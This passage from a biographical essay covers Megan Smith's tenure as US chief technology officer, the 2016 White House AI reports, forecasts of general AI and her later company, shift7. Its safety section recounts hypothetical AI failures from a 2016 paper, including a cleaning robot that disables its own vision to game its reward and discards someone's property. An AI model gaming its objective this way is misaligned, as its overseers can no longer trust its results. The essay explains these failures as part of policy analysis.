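The Congressional Research Service's 2010 warning proved fair. Smith's office could not get money from Congress for programmes that needed it, and programmes that relied on goodwill had uneven results. In December 2014, three months after she started, the Associated Press reported on pledges worth $20 million to train computer science teachers in *White House focuses on computer science in schools* (2014). It wrote that Obama's use of his "convening power" to get round Congress had produced "generally modest results".

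Smith answered that a CTO is valuable for being present in policy discussions. She described the job to FedScoop as "a very plus-one role", in which the CTO suggests how technology could help with other people's policies. Her argument has some merit, since good advice can shape a decision without leaving much trace, but the lack of a trace also makes her influence hard to check. The recruits and the new data science post are easier to credit to her office than any change in policy.

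Her links with Google also raise questions because, as The Tech observed, Google and other technology companies were often at odds with regulators over privacy, drones, patents and net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike). Smith told the paper that part of her role was to influence policy on such matters across government. Macgillivray, who had also worked at Google, advised on several of them. Google also donated to the computer science campaign that Smith's office was promoting.

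Smith described her task as bringing "talented American innovators" together with "actually quite talented regulators", so that the rules could adapt to new technology. Regulators need to understand what they regulate, and the White House could hardly find experienced technologists without hiring from the industry. But Google also wanted the rules to adapt, and friendlier talks between regulators and companies do not remove a conflict of interest. None of this shows that Smith favoured Google in any particular decision.

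### After January 2017

Smith left on 20 January 2017, when Obama's term ended. Two weeks earlier, Obama had signed a law that established the post in law for the first time. Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government, welcomed the change, saying it made the job permanent, but regretted that future CTOs would report to the director of OSTP, a step further from the president.

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 6612. Director; Associate Directors*, the president "is authorized to designate" one of OSTP's associate directors as CTO but does not have to, so "permanent" was too strong a word for the post. Donald Trump left it formally empty for two and a half years. His deputy CTO, Michael Kratsios, did the work in the meantime and became the fourth US CTO in August 2019, after the Senate confirmed him. Kratsios told FedScoop that he had taken a "very different track" and concentrated on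 policy for technologies such as artificial intelligence, quantum computing and 5G. Joe Biden never filled the post, though Macgillivray came back as principal deputy. Ethan Klein, Trump's choice in his second term, became the fifth US CTO in January 2026.

The TechHire grants were due to run only until June 2020. Computer Science for All has lasted longer, through research grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* still lists projects from the 2024 budget year in Colorado, Hawaii, Mississippi and elsewhere. The same request proposed cutting the agency's account for STEM education by 75.4 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

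## Artificial intelligence in the White House, and shift7 afterwards

In Smith's last nine months at the White House, her office was also central to the Obama administration's work on artificial intelligence (AI). The main product was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published on 12 October. The council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, had chartered a subcommittee on AI and machine learning, in which computers derive rules from data, in May 2016. The subcommittee developed the report.

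Two of the subcommittee's three officers worked for Smith. Her deputy, Ed Felten, was a co-chair, and Terah Lyons, one of her policy advisers, was executive secretary. The other co-chair, Michael Garris, came from the Commerce Department's standards institute. Twenty departments and agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, had seats, as did seven White House offices.

Between 24 May and 7 July, OSTP and its partners held five public workshops, in Seattle, Washington DC, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. The subjects ranged from law to safety to the economy, and more than 2,000 people attended in person. OSTP also asked the public for written comments and received 161, from individuals, academics, non-profit groups and companies. Felten and Lyons (2016) announced the release of the comments in September.

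### Smith's own part

Smith signed the covering letter with John Holdren, the president's science adviser. The acknowledgements thank staff across the government without naming anyone, so it is unclear whether she drafted any of the text, argued over its positions or mainly approved what Felten's group produced. Her biography at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics, credits her with co-creating "AI town halls", which may refer to the 2016 workshops.

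Some passages match her interests closely. The council noted that women made up 18 percent of computer science graduates and 13.7 percent of participants at a leading AI conference in 2015, and it presented Computer Science for All as part of the solution. But many of the public comments raised the same concern, so the match is not evidence that she wrote these passages.

### What the council recommended

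The report contains 23 recommendations, mostly for federal agencies. Many would have an agency explore, monitor or continue something. The only one with a deadline is for a second report, covering jobs, by the end of the year.

The council wanted agencies to start with their existing rules when regulating AI. An agency should first assess whether those rules cover the risk, counting the dangers AI removes as well as those it adds, and adapt them if they do not. It should also look for ways to lower the cost to innovators without making anyone less safe. People who submitted comments generally agreed that broad regulation of AI would be a mistake for now.

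The new federal rule on small drones, in force since August, showed how this could work. The Federal Aviation Administration allowed widespread commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds, but only by day, at 400 feet or lower, within sight of a licensed operator and not over people. It planned to relax these limits as flight data showed this was safe. This method works well when failures are small and frequent enough to learn from, but less well for a technology whose first serious failure might be very large. The council's chapter on regulation does not cover that case.

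The council also wanted the government to watch for signs of general AI, a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. Researchers suggested looking for systems that could handle broader and less structured tasks, single methods that replaced several older ones, and progress on transfer learning, which applies what a system has learned from one task to another. The council's example was a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian, all tasks that ordinary chatbots can now do. The council warned that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to follow, but it could only ask industry to keep the government informed.

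The council's other main request was for a steady increase in government spending on AI research. The unclassified part of that spending was about $1.1 billion in 2015. The council emphasized basic research most, which companies tend to neglect because they pay the whole cost and everyone shares the benefit. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, had told the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it.

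### Fairness, safety and control

The council treated unfair decisions and unsafe machines as closely related engineering problems. In both cases a system does something its makers did not intend, so good intentions are not enough, and the makers need evidence before release that such behavior is unlikely. The council borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a program learns to spot false names. Because invented names are often unique, the program learns to flag any first name that appears only once in its data as probably false. It then wrongly rejects more people from a small ethnic group with its own names, although nobody meant to treat them differently and the data represents the population accurately.

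High average accuracy can hide such failures. One program captioned most photos correctly but labelled some close-ups of dark-skinned people as gorillas. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued at the Pittsburgh workshop that the best protection was to list many possible bad outcomes and test for each. But testers can only look for failures they have thought of.

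Much of the section on safety and control is about the failures they have not thought of. A system that works in the "closed world" of a laboratory will meet objects and events outside it that its designers never planned for. The council's position was that nobody should deploy a system without justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. For specific problems it quoted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from earlier in 2016 whose first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop. The paper imagines a cleaning robot that might go wrong in several ways:

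- It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision. Researchers call this reward hacking.
- It throws away something that belongs to somebody, because people cannot check each of its decisions.
- It tries out a new mopping method and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It learned its habits on a factory floor, and some of them are dangerous in an office.

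The council's long-term remedy was to make AI more like aircraft and bridge engineering, with established theory, trained professionals and rigorous methods. It asked AI specialists, safety specialists and their professional societies to work towards this. The diagnosis was sound, but the recommendation gave no federal agency anything to do. The recommendations on fairness were firmer. Agencies that used AI for important decisions about individuals should test whether it was effective and fair, and agencies that funded its use by state or local governments should review the terms of their grants. The council also asked the government to finish a single policy on autonomous weapons.

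### The 20-year forecast

In the covering letter, Holdren and Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would broadly match or exceed human intelligence within 20 years (by October 2036). But they expected machines to overtake people at more and more individual tasks.

The council based its forecast mainly on expert opinion, agreeing with what it described as a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It added that researchers had made little headway in decades of trying to turn narrow systems into general ones, and that earlier forecasters had been far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

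Other evidence in the same report makes "very unlikely" look too strong. The council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040, four years after the letter's cut-off. It said expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away. It also cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. "Unlikely" would have been easier to defend, and the letter to the December report, which Smith also signed, uses that word. That letter gives no reason for dropping "very", and the change may mean nothing.

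Half of the 20 years have now passed, and some forecasters expect the event very soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) reported that all its contributors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026) reported that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. These groups could be wrong too, but they are looking only one or two years ahead and can study far more capable systems than anyone had in 2016. The letter's forecast has not failed, since it has ten years to run, but the odds it gave now look badly wrong.

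The council's policy argument is much stronger if the forecast is right. The council held that fears of superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, because the right steps in the near to medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. The government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems it already had, and fund research on the later ones. That is sensible if the danger is several decades off. With only ten or fifteen years to prepare, a government that took the danger seriously might want legal powers over the most advanced systems well before it needed to use them, powers it would otherwise have no reason to seek. The advice to watch for milestones partly guarded against the danger arriving sooner than forecast.

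### The critics and the report on jobs

Reviewers in 2016 paid more attention to jobs. Feldman (2016), in *White House Ponders the Ramifications of AI*, called the October report's brief treatment of job losses a "glaring omission", though he acknowledged that a second study was coming. He also thought "automation" was the wrong word, because AI would do more than take over repetitive tasks. He cited economists who expected it to reach skilled work in medicine, law and education.

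Dave Gershgorn, who covered AI for Quartz, made a broader complaint in Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) that the report and its companion research plan left most of the bigger questions to future legislators and relied mainly on economic forces to bring about the futures they described. He was largely right, but the administration had three months left, and Smith's post was only advisory.

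The second report, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), came out on 20 December. Staff from five White House offices produced it, and Smith was one of five officials who signed the letter, so her own contribution is even harder to identify than in the October report.

It collected estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two, which ranged from 9 to 47 percent. Shrinking and closing businesses eliminated about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, and employers normally created slightly more. The economy could therefore absorb large losses if they came slowly and were not too concentrated in occupations that were hard to leave. The White House team expected most of the threatened jobs to be low-paid and to require less education. A short official summary, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence,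 Automation, and the Economy* (2016), named drivers and cashiers. Today's systems, which write software and prove theorems, are closer to the technology Feldman had in mind.

The team proposed investing in AI, educating and training people for new kinds of work, and helping those who lost their jobs, for example through stronger unemployment insurance and new wage insurance. These proposals were advice to the next administration, which took office a month later. The results of the later TechHire trial give reason to doubt how much training can do alone.

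### shift7

Smith founded shift7 in 2017. Some accounts give 2018, but Fortune (2017) already described her as its chief executive that November. shift7 lists two other co-founders, Puneet Kaur Ahira and Susan Alzner. Ahira had been a special adviser in Smith's White House office. Until 2018, Alzner led the United Nations office that deals with non-governmental groups, and Alzner's arrival may explain the later date.

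Smith told Roadtrip Nation, a careers site, that at shift7 she works "to leverage what already exists in the tech sphere and accelerate that". This resembles her business development work at Google, although Google could also buy what she found.

One of her first projects after government was the Tech Jobs Tour, which she helped launch in 2017. It visited more than 20 American cities to connect people, especially those the industry tended to overlook, with local technology employers. Its aim was much the same as TechHire's.

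The UN Solutions Summit predates shift7. According to the company, Smith, then US CTO, and Ahira created it in 2015 with Alzner's UN office and the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work. The occasion was the adoption that September of the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 targets for 2030 on issues such as equality, the oceans and economic inclusion. A month earlier, the UN had invited anyone to post a solution they were already working on. Smith told graduates at Smith College in 2016 that more than 800 entries arrived in two weeks from over 100 countries.

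A volunteer committee chose fewer than one in fifty entries. The 14 people selected presented their work at the UN an hour after its members had adopted the goals. One team wanted to use drones to plant a billion trees a year. Another taught law in Ugandan prisons, so that inmates without lawyers could argue for their own release. A Nigerian radio host with two million listeners was renting out shared cold storage at food markets.

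The format resembles Solve for X, except that the entrants had already started work. The number of entries shows that an open call can reach a great many people quickly. To learn whether an hour at the UN helped the 14 achieve more than they would have anyway, someone would have to follow them and some of the rejected entrants for several years. Smith and her partners created the event, but the credit for the trees, the legal training and the cold storage belongs to the people who did that work.

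shift7 has also begun working with Navajo and Lakota Sioux partners who want local economies that depend less on extractive industries such as mining. The communities lead, and the company offers patient help with business development.

### What she has said about AI

Smith's clearest statement on AI in her own name dates from November 2017, ten months after she left the White House. Elon Musk had called AI an "existential risk" that summer, and Fortune asked her about it at a conference where she appeared with Ahira. Smith said that a "robot apocalypse" could happen. She hoped it could be avoided if people worked to "broaden participation" in building AI and thought hard about which values they wanted it to have. She also called for discussions about weaponised AI and how people could control it, but conceded that even this might not work. She said of Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking,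 who had given similar warnings, "maybe they're right, maybe they're not."

Ahira estimated that about 10,000 people in roughly seven countries were writing all of the world's AI, and said that they were training it on very biased data. Smith worried that a system that learns from what people do would learn the bad things too.

This is her familiar argument for inclusion applied to a new danger, and it addresses only part of that danger. A wider group of developers is more likely to notice when a program fails people like themselves, and has a better claim to decide which values a system should have. But Hardt's example shows that a program can be unfair even when its makers aren't prejudiced. Ensuring that a very capable system keeps to the values its developers chose is also a technical problem, and a more varied team has no special means of solving it. The cleaning robot that switches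 off its own vision is a simple example of this problem.

At a later event held by the software company OpenText, Smith said that the rise of AI should not lead people to expect machines to do everything for them, according to Course Compare's *Why former Obama CTO Megan Smith may be the ideal advocate*.

Smith has an advisory role at the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, founded to expose bias in AI, beginning with software that analyses faces. Biographies from MIT and the Shorenstein Center list the League among her boards. Her other boards include the organising committee of the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics and Vital Voices, which supports women leaders. The MIT Media Lab lists her as a former member of its advisory council. Her fellowship at the Shorenstein Center was for research on how new and long-standing technologies affect society.

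Statements by Smith about the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The two reports she signed in 2016 are a poor guide to her views on these systems, because they set out the Obama administration's agreed position on much weaker technology.
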